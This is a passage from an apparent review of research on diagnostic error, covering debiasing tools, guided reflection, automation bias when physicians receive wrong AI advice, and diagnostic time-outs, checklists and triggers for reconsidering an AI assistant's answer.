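O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial with more experienced participants, mostly qualified doctors. Half used a tool called SLOW, which prompted them to ask after each case whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Those using the tool got an average of 2.8 of the ten cases right, against 3.1 for those without it. They took only about two minutes longer over all ten cases, so the tool may not have slowed them much. About three quarters of the people who started the trial gave too few usable answers to be counted, which left 76 participants instead of the planned 168.

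In separate interviews, doctors and students talked through the same cases aloud. Those who tried the tool liked it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it led to safer plans even when the diagnosis was still wrong. That benefit would matter to patients, but the trial did not measure it. Hospitals could easily be misled if they judge a debiasing course by asking whether doctors found it useful.

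At least one trial has had a contrary result. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them, and then made fewer mistakes on vignettes. The trial covered only bipolar disorder in children, so the course may have improved participants' knowledge of the disorder as well as their habits of thought. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concluded from the wider literature that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know brings small but consistent gains.

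Bias training also depends on people being able to recognise biases. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017), 37 expert physicians each judged eight cases and failed to agree on which biases were present. All were generalists who belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they had more interest in the subject than most doctors who might attend a course. Their disagreement makes experiments that count correct diagnoses better evidence than experts' readings of old cases, but it does not show that bias rarely causes errors.

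### Guided reflection

Guided reflection depends less on clinicians' insight into their own thinking. They write down their first diagnosis, list the findings for and against it, do the same for some alternatives, rank them all and then choose. For the woman with the clot in her lung, the physician would list the cough, raised temperature and X-ray shadow as evidence for pneumonia and, if somebody had noticed it, the swollen calf as evidence against.

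The evidence for guided reflection is better. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth reviewed 44 studies of ways to improve diagnostic decisions, with a total of 4,380 participants, and calculated a pooled effect of 0.38 standard deviations for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. Methodological problems prevented them from calculating a pooled effect for any other method, including debiasing workshops and checklists.

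Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had reason to expect a similar benefit, because an earlier review by Lambe had rated guided reflection the most consistently successful method. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* describes their experiment, which randomly assigned 186 students in Ireland to three groups and gave each student four written cases. One group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two filled in a reflection table with either two or six alternative diagnoses. The final diagnosis was right in 47% of cases with first impressions alone, 42% with the short table and 41% with the long one. These differences could have been due to chance.

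The students' revisions are more informative than the averages. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Yet their tables included the correct diagnosis in about 70% of cases. Some of that comes from listing several guesses, but the figure still suggests that many students could think of the right disease without recognising that it was correct. They needed to know which findings distinguish it from the others.

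Lambe and colleagues point out that their cases were difficult but not complex, since no patient had a second disease, and that earlier studies had found that reflection helped mainly in complex cases. Students may also have less to gain than doctors, for the reason Sherbino and colleagues gave. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that reflection helps beginners, but it does not overturn the pooled result.

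A meta-analysis led by Staal, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), included 29 studies with 2,732 participants. It covered only tools that clinicians could use while seeing patients and excluded those meant for teaching. Results varied a good deal between studies, but much of the variation disappeared when the researchers removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand. The effect in the remaining studies was 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29).

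An effect of 0.20 is small. A randomly chosen person from the group with the tool would score higher than one from the group without it about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tool were useless. The gain in correct diagnoses depends on how widely scores vary. In Lambe's control group the standard deviation was 26 percentage points, so an effect of 0.20 would be about five points, or one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases. Those students diagnosed only four cases each, so luck spread their scores more widely. In the SLOW trial, with ten cases each, the standard deviation works out at about 15 points, so the same effect would be three points, or one more correct diagnosis in every 33 cases.

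Staal's team calls such improvements clinically important and thinks hospitals could use the tools routinely. That is reasonable for a tool that takes a minute, but most errors would remain. In Lambe's control group, five more correct diagnoses in every hundred would have reduced the number of wrong ones from 53 to 48.

### Knowledge that protects against bias

In Mamede's 2020 experiment, *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, researchers taught 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil about diseases instead of about bias. Some residents diagnosed cases of chronic diarrhoea and others diagnosed cases of jaundice. Both groups compared the possible diagnoses and received feedback.

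A week later the researchers biased the residents towards either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. Everyone then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six patients had something else. On the cases that might have misled them, residents who had studied the relevant symptom the week before were more accurate than those who had studied the other symptom. Both groups had practised, so a general habit of thinking harder cannot explain the difference.

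*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, a related experiment with 62 residents in the Netherlands, measured knowledge instead of teaching it. For each of 24 findings, residents had two seconds to decide whether it belonged to a given disease. Those who did well on the findings that distinguish similar diseases gave the biased diagnosis in an average of 0.35 cases out of four, compared with 0.97 for the others. Residents with more knowledge may differ in other ways, such as general ability, so the Brazilian experiment is stronger evidence that knowledge itself protects against the bias.

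These results partly support both sides of the argument over bias and knowledge. Seeing cases of one disease made residents more likely to diagnose it again, so bias can cause errors in people who have been practising medicine for years. But the size of the effect depended on what they knew. These results suggest that bias causes errors mostly when a physician lacks the facts that would contradict the first idea.

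The protection is narrow. Comparing the causes of jaundice gives no obvious help with chest pain, so a hospital would have to teach one symptom after another. A physician who consults an AI assistant about an unfamiliar specialty is almost certainly asking about something that this kind of teaching has not covered. The Brazilian researchers also tested the residents only a week after the teaching, so the benefit may not last.

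### The trial of wrong advice from ChatGPT

The best-known test of wrong AI advice is a trial that NEJM AI published in 2026. The details here come from its 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. For half of the physicians, all six recommendations were error-free. For the others, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

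Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a raw difference of 11.6 points. The trial's headline figure of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint) is adjusted using a statistical model meant to remove the influence of other differences between the groups, which can easily arise by chance with 22 people in each. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, a raw difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted one of 18.3.

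These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If they cover all six vignettes, and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, then the raw loss on the other three was about 23 points. Physicians who chose not to consult ChatGPT would have further reduced the measured effect.

However, some of the loss may reflect missing help rather than harm, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same three vignettes. Suppose that physicians working alone would score 75% on them, that correct advice raises this to 85% and that wrong advice lowers it to 62%. Of the 23-point gap, 10 points would be the benefit of correct advice and 13 would be the harm from wrong advice. The study had no group that worked alone, so its results don't show how much of the real gap was harm.

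The trial also cannot show whether training helps, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. The course did not fully protect them, but it may have prevented a larger loss. Medical schools are starting to offer similar teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combines a lecture on the limits of AI with practice on a chatbot. To find out whether such courses work, researchers would have to assign some people to take one and others to wait, then give both groups the same flawed advice.

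Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the conclusion that the physicians showed automation bias. They argue that wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians in the same way. A resident who hears from a senior doctor that an X-ray shows pneumonia will look at it with pneumonia in mind. If nothing more than this happened in Pakistan, the trial measured the effect of wrong information, and it made no difference that the information came from a machine.

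The dispute affects which remedy a hospital should choose. If physicians trust machines too readily, lessons in how language models fail might help. If they trust any well-written opinion on a case they find hard, such lessons would not address the problem, and the hospital would do better to improve the advice or give physicians an independent way to check it.

To settle the question, researchers would need a control group that received the same flawed text, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. If scores fell equally in both groups, Zwaan and her co-authors would be right. If scores fell further when the advice carried ChatGPT's name, the extra loss would be automation bias in the proper sense. A third group with no advice would show how much of the loss was harm done by the flawed advice. Judging by the precision of the original result, researchers would need at least 60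 physicians in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two labels.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that raises the same difficulty, with larger differences. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience gave protection, as the knowledge view would predict, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The study again reports no figure for the same radiologists working alone, and it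 did not test the effect of attributing the suggestions to a colleague.

### How often a right answer gives way

Studies that record what clinicians think without AI come closer to measuring harm. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The percentage matters because some genetic tests, given too little tumour DNA, can miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% cut-off. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI that made its own mistakes and was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

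In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, the experts moved from the right side of the cut-off to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate. The researchers report this 7% as the rate of automation bias, and it falls within the 6% to 11% range in an earlier review of other specialties. In 29 readings, a correct AI estimate moved the expert from the wrong side to the right side. On average, however, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI. An assistant can therefore make estimates better on average and still move slightly more of them to the wrong side of a treatment cut-off than to the right side.

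The experts seem to have moved partway towards the AI's estimates rather than adopting them. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own earlier one. An expert who had judged an image at 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up a little below 30%, on the other side of the cut-off. More experienced experts gave the AI's figure less weight.

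Time pressure had a mixed effect, although on the attention view it should have made matters worse. The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. They moved from right to wrong in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the limit, but under the limit these wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

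The 7% may include some changes that the AI didn't cause. Experts vary when they estimate tumour cells by eye, so some would have crossed the cut-off at the second reading without any AI, and the study had no group that read the images twice unaided. But the 560 readings also include those in which this kind of harm was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Among the readings where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share of right answers lost must have been higher than 7%.

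The total harm from an assistant's errors depends heavily on how often it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 12 observations, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and lost accuracy as a result. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. A low overall rate of harm can reflect a good AI, so it may not show how alert the people using it were.

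### When the evidence contradicts the AI

In the studies described so far, clinicians who doubted the AI had no new evidence to test their doubts. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians evidence that the AI was wrong, one patient at a time. Physicians recruited online imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients, half labelled by an AI as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups of patients responded identically.

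In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for patients labelled highly sensitive and for the others. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians gave 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct answer was zero. The physicians gave 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the others.

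Part of the explanation is how the physicians collected their evidence. In the first experiment they followed the AI's label and treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive. This left them only about three untreated patients of that kind out of 30, so they had hardly anything to compare the treated patients with. They therefore missed the evidence that would have shown that the label was wrong. Their ratings for these patients were also close to 70 in both experiments, the percentage who recovered after treatment, so many physicians may have been reporting how often treated patients got better rather than how much the drug had contributed.

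It is less clear that AI was the cause. Vinas and colleagues had earlier given the task to members of the public without presenting the labels as an AI's work, and those participants made the same mistake. This fits the argument of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that people follow wrong information whatever its source, although the two studies also differed in their participants. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable, or who had a better opinion of AI in general, did not follow it more closely.

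Viñas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been sensible. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no knowledge with which to question the labels, and medicine teaches doctors to follow an established classification unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. These reasons justify their decisions about whom to treat better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Viñas told DHInsights, in *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), that training in critical thinking reduces this illusion of cause and effect, but the two experiments did not test such training. A simpler remedy might be a table of recovery rates with and without the drug, since the physicians had to keep these figures in their heads.

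### Forced steps that add information

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Their participants were members of the public, not physicians, and some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who were shown the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Doctors, by contrast, liked SLOW, but it did not improve their answers.

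Later tests with physicians have tended to add information to the forced step. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, closely resembles the NEJM AI trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be anything from trivial to about as large as the harm in the earlier trial.

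According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour of each light depended on how confident three AI models were in the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the last of which also generated the recommendations. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Unlike a general warning, a red light identifies which answer to doubt. Everyone in that half of the trial also saw the general accuracy figure, so it is unclear from the result which of the two helped. The accuracy figure seems unlikely to explain most of the benefit, because it was the same for all six vignettes and did not indicate which three recommendations were wrong.

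The method may work less well on mistakes that an AI makes by itself. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the models rating them had no particular tendency to make those errors. When ChatGPT itself makes the error, GPT-5.1 may approve its own mistake and the other two models may share it, so the light may not turn red.

A study of skin disease shows that information can both help and mislead physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the response of an AI assistant called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they agreed with it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy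 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Most of the harm came from citations that seemed to support a wrong answer. In 48 cases the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they found no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they did. The researchers did not control which citations looked convincing, and some wrong answers may have been persuasive for other reasons. No group saw CORA's answers without having to rate the citations, so the effect of the rating itself is unknown.

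Yet trusting the citations was usually the better choice. In cases where the physician and CORA disagreed at first and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 in which the physician saw support in the citations. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 in which the physician saw none. Physicians who accepted a wrong answer that seemed well supported were therefore following a rule that usually works. Telling them to be more sceptical of citations would have saved some of the 15 right answers they lost this way, but might have lost some of the 93 corrections they made on the same kind of evidence.

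More text from the same AI may not correct its errors, because an explanation written to justify a wrong answer gives the reader more reasons to believe it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and neither additional step-by-step reasoning nor further analysis restored it.

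A forced step seems to work better when it supplies new information, provided the information is relevant to the case and independent of the advice being checked. After reflection alone, Lambe's students corrected 30 diagnoses but changed 40 from right to wrong. Chanda's physicians, who had an answer and sources to read, corrected nearly five diagnoses for every one they changed from right to wrong. The comparison is rough, because the students were less experienced and CORA's answers were mostly right. Mamede's experiment in Brazil is stronger evidence, because it randomly assigned who received relevant knowledge and found that the knowledge protected against a bias. None of these studies gave all clinicians the same wrong AI advice and the same compulsory pause, and varied only whether the pause included new information.

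## Diagnostic time-outs and checklists

Clinicians on a busy ward are rarely prompted to reconsider a diagnosis once they have settled on it. Diagnostic time-outs are meant to prompt them, usually with a card or an on-screen list of questions. Researchers have also tested checklists of possible diagnoses, which can remind clinicians of diseases they have not considered. Some of these studies involved real patients, unlike most studies of debiasing, but nearly all were small.

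### How a time-out works

In *Developing, pilot testing, and refining requirements for 3 EHR-integrated interventions*, Garber, Garabedian and colleagues (2023) describe a five-step time-out they designed with clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Suppose the hospital had admitted the woman with the clot in her lung, and her doctors were treating her for pneumonia, but she was not getting better.

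1. The team names the working diagnosis, pneumonia, and asks whether the patient might understand it differently.
2. They identify what fits and what doesn't. The cough and the X-ray shadow fit, but the failure of the antibiotics does not.
3. They discuss alternatives, including a second disease or a complication of treatment, and ask whether they have ruled out the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. Pulmonary embolism is one of these.
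4. They look for gaps in the work so far, go back to the patient, her family and her records, and consider more tests. Someone may now ask about her legs.
5. They tell her what they are still unsure about and write it in the record.

The procedure took two to three minutes per simulated case. Its second and third steps resemble guided reflection, but in the fourth the team returns to the bedside, where they can gather new information. Vignettes cannot measure that benefit. The Child Health Patient Safety Organization's *Team Diagnostic Timeout Template* also includes nurses, specialists and the patient's family in the discussion, any of whom may have the missing information.

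A surgical time-out is an easier task than a diagnostic one. AHRQ points out that the standard surgical checklist starts with confirming the patient's identity, and that a well-known checklist for preventing infections from intravenous lines starts with washing hands. Both prevent errors in which people have the right plan but skip a step or operate on the wrong limb. The correct limb is already in the record, whereas nobody in a diagnostic time-out knows the right answer. With an item such as "What else can it be?", clinicians re-examine their work without knowing what they have missed, and AHRQ considers it an open question whether a checklist can prevent diagnostic errors of this kind.

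Checking what information an AI assistant received does resemble the surgical task. The patient's age, current medicines and latest blood results are all on record, so a short checklist could help a physician confirm that the assistant has them. This would prevent some wrong answers caused by missing information, but not those the assistant gives after receiving a complete description.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

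A randomised pilot at the University of Iowa tested diagnostic checklists on 100 patients in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. Seven physicians worked as usual. Another seven took the history, examined the patient and gave their diagnosis, then read aloud from a card for the patient's main symptom. Each card listed an average of 22 possible causes, with an ace of spades beside those that would be dangerous to miss. A month later, the investigators used medical records and phone calls to find out whether the diagnosis was right.

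The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with the checklist cards and 17.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the card increased the average number of diagnoses a physician considered from 4.3 to 6.5. But it led to a corrected diagnosis for only one of the 53 patients in the checklist group, whose physician realised that medicines, not kidney failure, were making the patient's legs swell. One patient in 53 is about two percentage points, so even if the gap of nearly seven points was real, reading the card cannot explain most of it. The physicians may have thought harder from the start because they knew they would be reading the card later.

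The emergency physicians' results look better. Their error rate was 19.1% with the cards and 45% without. But this compares three physicians with two, and the investigators chose the comparison after the trial. The cards did little harm. They took 80 seconds to read on average, no physician abandoned a correct diagnosis, and only one ordered an extra test. The investigators calculated that a trial would need 230 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%.

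A checklist can also leave out the disease the patient has. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested the effect of such an omission on 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness and could order up to 30 tests on a computer. One group had no help. A second group was told to write down and rank the diagnoses they considered. A third group got the same instructions and a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the correct one for only three of their six patients. These students knew the list might be incomplete.

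Students were right in 75% of cases when the list contained the correct diagnosis and 43% when it did not. Those without help were right in 49%, and those who only wrote down alternatives in 53%. Only the improvement to 75% was clearly larger than chance would explain. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a list improves accuracy overall if it contains the correct diagnosis for at least one patient in five, because students scored 26 points higher than those without help when it did and six points lower when it did not.

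The effect on confidence is more worrying. On a scale from 10 to 100, students without help rated their confidence at 59 on average. Students with the list averaged 73 when it contained the correct diagnosis and 68 when it did not. A list that omitted the correct diagnosis therefore raised students' confidence without improving their accuracy.

An AI assistant's differential diagnosis is also a list, and because it is specific to the patient, it should contain the right answer far more often than one time in five. But a physician cannot find its omissions by rereading it. If the assistant left out pulmonary embolism for a breathless patient, the physician would see it on a separate list of the causes of breathlessness written by specialists.

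### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of checklists tend to favour medical content over general advice. AHRQ describes an experiment in which a list of diagnoses improved accuracy on difficult cases, while a debiasing list with items such as "Did I obtain a complete medical history?" did not. On easy cases, checklists made people less accurate. A hospital that required a checklist for every patient might therefore make more errors on routine cases, offsetting some of the gain on difficult ones. It could not simply limit the checklist to difficult cases, because some of them look easy, as the case of the woman with the clot did.

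In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues found 14 studies that measured whether a checklist reduced errors. Seven reported an improvement, six did not, and one had mixed results. The stronger study designs gave less encouraging results. Four of the five before-and-after studies reported an improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. In one of those two trials, clinicians reading X-rays with several abnormalities found 50% of the abnormalities with a checklist and 42% without.

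Checklists with concrete tasks, such as measuring the intervals on a heart tracing, reduced errors in five of seven studies, while checklists aimed at the clinician's thinking did so in four of ten. There are too few studies to be sure that the first kind works better, but the results fit AHRQ's explanation that a checklist can cover the fixed set of features on a heart tracing but not everything that might be wrong with a breathless patient.

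A separate review of interventions to reduce diagnostic error included only studies that measured objective patient outcomes. Eighteen of its 20 studies, published between 2012 and 2019, reported an improvement. This is weak evidence for time-outs in particular, because the review also covered technology, teaching and staffing changes, and only three of the studies were randomised trials, each testing a different type of intervention. Journals are also more likely to publish successes.

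### Prompting clinicians to pause

Clinicians have to remember to use a pocket checklist, whereas a prompt can remind them to pause. *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* (2018) describes a pilot that prompted primary care clinicians when a patient returned to urgent care within two weeks. An early return can mean that the first diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians received 135 alerts, answered 82 (61%) and reported taking new actions after 13% of all alerts (about 18). When the researchers reviewed the charts six months later, the diagnosis had changed in 13% of cases. The patients whose diagnoses changed may not be the ones for whom clinicians took new actions, so the figures do not show how many errors the pauses caught. Clinicians found the pauses brief but would have preferred real-time prompts for higher-risk patients.

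The Boston team tried to identify those patients with software that added up warning signs in the electronic health record, such as a language barrier, a recent emergency visit, a rising need for oxygen or the involvement of three or more specialist teams. A dashboard showed a green, yellow or red flag for each patient. Yellow meant the clinician should consider a time-out, and red meant they should take one. Patients could also report doubts about their diagnosis in a questionnaire.

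Garber and colleagues tested an early version on ten real cases. One was a 65-year-old man with unexplained abdominal pain who got worse over 12 days in hospital and died. His flag stayed green, although the doctors who reviewed the case thought it should have changed. The team then revised the score to give more weight to what happens after admission.

Goyal, Dalal and colleagues, in *Performance of an EHR-Embedded Prediction Algorithm for Identifying Diagnostic Errors*, compared the algorithm's risk ratings with errors that expert reviewers found in 175 patients' records. The algorithm rated 63% of patients with a harmful error as high risk, but it also rated half the patients without one as high risk. About 11% of high-risk patients had suffered a harmful error, compared with 7% of the others. Accounting for the uncertainty of the recorded diagnosis improved these figures to 17% and 4%.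 A low rating was therefore mildly reassuring, but most high-risk ratings were false alarms.

Many clinicians would not have taken a diagnostic time-out even for a patient flagged as high-risk. Lam, Dalal and colleagues, in *Development and Piloting of a Real-Time Ehr-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error*, asked the teams caring for 99 patients whether they would take a time-out, and received at least one reply for only 43 patients. Clinicians said yes for 7% of low-risk cases, 25% of moderate-risk cases and 54% of high-risk cases.

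*An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care* reports results for the whole Boston programme. Reviewers judged 339 cases from before the programme and 336 from after it began, and the estimated error rate fell from 20.9% to 16.5%. The estimate is so uncertain that the programme could have halved the odds of an error or raised them by almost half. The Covid-19 pandemic began between the two periods, and the doctors who judged the cases had taken part in the programme. A poster by Garber, Lam and colleagues reports fewer harmful errors among high-risk patients, but this finding comes from an after-the-fact analysis.

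Staff can also call time-outs. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching nurses on a 48-bed children's unit to do so. The nurses called 13 time-outs in six months. Six led to further investigation and two to a higher level of care. In an earlier pilot, eight clinicians in a children's hospital chose which cases to give a time-out, mostly by intuition, and took new actions in all of them.

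Pauses seem to lead to action far more often when people choose the cases than when software does, although the studies differ too much for a strict comparison. But people choose patients they are already worried about. Garber and colleagues warn that a patient with several risk factors could be missed if the clinician is overconfident. An overconfident clinician is also unlikely to question an AI assistant that agrees with them.

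### What should trigger a pause over an AI's answer

The Boston software looked for patients whose clinicians might be wrong, whereas a trigger for AI advice has to identify AI answers that might be wrong. The trial of coloured lights partly tested this idea, but half of its recommendations contained planted errors. Errors are much rarer in clinical practice, so most warnings there might be false and clinicians might respond to them differently.

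Disagreement between the clinician and the AI assistant is an obvious trigger for a diagnostic time-out. Detecting it takes little extra work if clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the assistant's, and it can expose the clinician's mistakes as well as the assistant's. But this trigger won't prompt a time-out when both diagnoses are wrong in the same way, such as when both are pneumonia and the patient has something else.

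A program could put the same case to the assistant several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change between runs. If the assistant ranks pneumonia first in three of five runs and embolism first in the other two, the physician has good reason to look again. This check takes none of the physician's time until it finds a discrepancy. It fails when the assistant makes the same mistake in every run, as it might if nobody had told it about the patient's swollen calf. The assistant's stated confidence could also trigger a time-out, provided it is lower when the answer is wrong.

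Prompts could also depend on the patient's symptoms, so that a rare or dangerous presentation always gets a second look. They should not depend on the assistant's diagnosis, because a rule that prompted the physician only when the assistant named a dangerous disease would miss the cases in which the assistant had overlooked one. But many dangerous diseases begin with common symptoms, and requiring a pause for every breathless patient would interrupt emergency physicians very often.

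Later events can reveal errors that none of these triggers would catch. The Child Health Patient Safety Organization's template recommends a time-out when a patient fails to improve, moves to a higher level of care or has findings that do not make sense, or when a parent or staff member is concerned. A patient can fail to improve even when the physician and the assistant are both certain of the diagnosis.

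A group of US academic hospitals is trying a trigger of this kind. According to WashU's *Hospitalists take next steps to Implement Diagnostic Accuracy Improvements*, 15 institutions planned to launch a "diagnostic cross-check" in October 2025. *Local Implementation of a National Diagnostic Cross Check Intervention* describes one hospital's version, in which 11 trained volunteers take turns carrying the pager of the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly deteriorate. An emergency prompts a structured discussion of the diagnosis between colleagues. But such triggers come late. The woman with the clot would have set off an alert for a return visit, but only after two days without treatment.

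### What a trigger can catch

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a trigger flags 100 answers, including 25 of the wrong ones. Then 25% of the flagged answers are wrong (25 / 100), compared with 2.8% of the unflagged ones (25 / 900). This would be a very good trigger by the standards of the Boston software. A trigger only as accurate as that software's high-risk rating would flag just over 500 of the 1,000 answers and catch about 32 of the 50 errors, but only 6% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

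Clinicians would also ignore some of the prompts. If they answered 61%, as in the outpatient pilot, about 15 of the 50 errors would get a second look. If they corrected half of those, more than 40 errors would remain. The result would be worse if clinicians skipped prompts mainly when they were busy and the case was complicated, because errors are probably more common then.

Even so, a good trigger could be better than having clinicians review everything. Suppose, as in the arithmetic for the autonomy view, that clinicians correct half of the wrong answers they review and change 3% of the right ones to wrong ones. If they reviewed all 1,000 answers, they would correct 25 and make 28 or 29 wrong, leaving patients slightly worse off. With the trigger, they would review only the 61 flagged answers, correct seven or eight and make one or two wrong, for a net gain of about six. The gain depends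 on clinicians not treating a flag as proof of an error. About 46 of the 61 flagged answers would be right, and if clinicians changed more than a sixth of those, the trigger would do more harm than good.

The other 25 errors do not trigger a prompt. Many are probably cases where the assistant gives the same plausible answer in every run, the patient's symptoms look ordinary and the physician agrees. Clinicians are also unlikely to catch these errors unaided, because nothing about the answer looks odd.

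The lack of a prompt could make clinicians less careful if they assumed that unflagged answers were safe. A clinician who would catch ten of the 50 errors without any prompts would catch seven or eight if they examined only flagged answers. A hospital could estimate how many errors its trigger was missing by having someone review a random sample of unflagged answers. At an error rate of 2.8%, the reviewer would read about 36 answers for each error they found.

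### How clinicians come to ignore prompts

A hospital could make the trigger more sensitive to catch more errors, but this would risk alert fatigue, in which people see so many unhelpful warnings that they start ignoring them. In the example, three out of four prompts concern a correct answer. With a trigger as inaccurate as the Boston software, the figure would be 15 out of 16. Dismissing a prompt would save a clinician a few minutes and nearly always be harmless, so it could easily become a habit. A clinician who dismissed the wrong prompt might not find out for weeks, or at all.

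Suppose the more sensitive trigger flags 300 answers, including 35 of the 50 errors instead of 25, but clinicians respond to only 30% of the prompts instead of 61%. They would then review more answers (90 instead of 61) but fewer of the errors (ten or eleven instead of 15).

Clinicians may also ignore tools that don't interrupt them. In a pilot at a large US academic hospital, physicians could use a diagnostic checklist, an app that suggested further diagnoses and several aids to concentration. They used the checklist on 17 of 44 shifts and the app on three. One physician dismissed the checklist as third-year medical school material, and others said they already had their own systems. Clinicians may therefore forget a time-out if it is optional and learn to dismiss it if it is compulsory.

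Clinicians in the Boston focus groups worried about alert fatigue and said they would distrust the flags unless someone explained how the software worked. A prompt might hold their attention better if it gave a specific reason, such as "The assistant gave two different diagnoses for this patient", because the physician could see at once whether the discrepancy mattered.

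## Second opinions from colleagues and from AI

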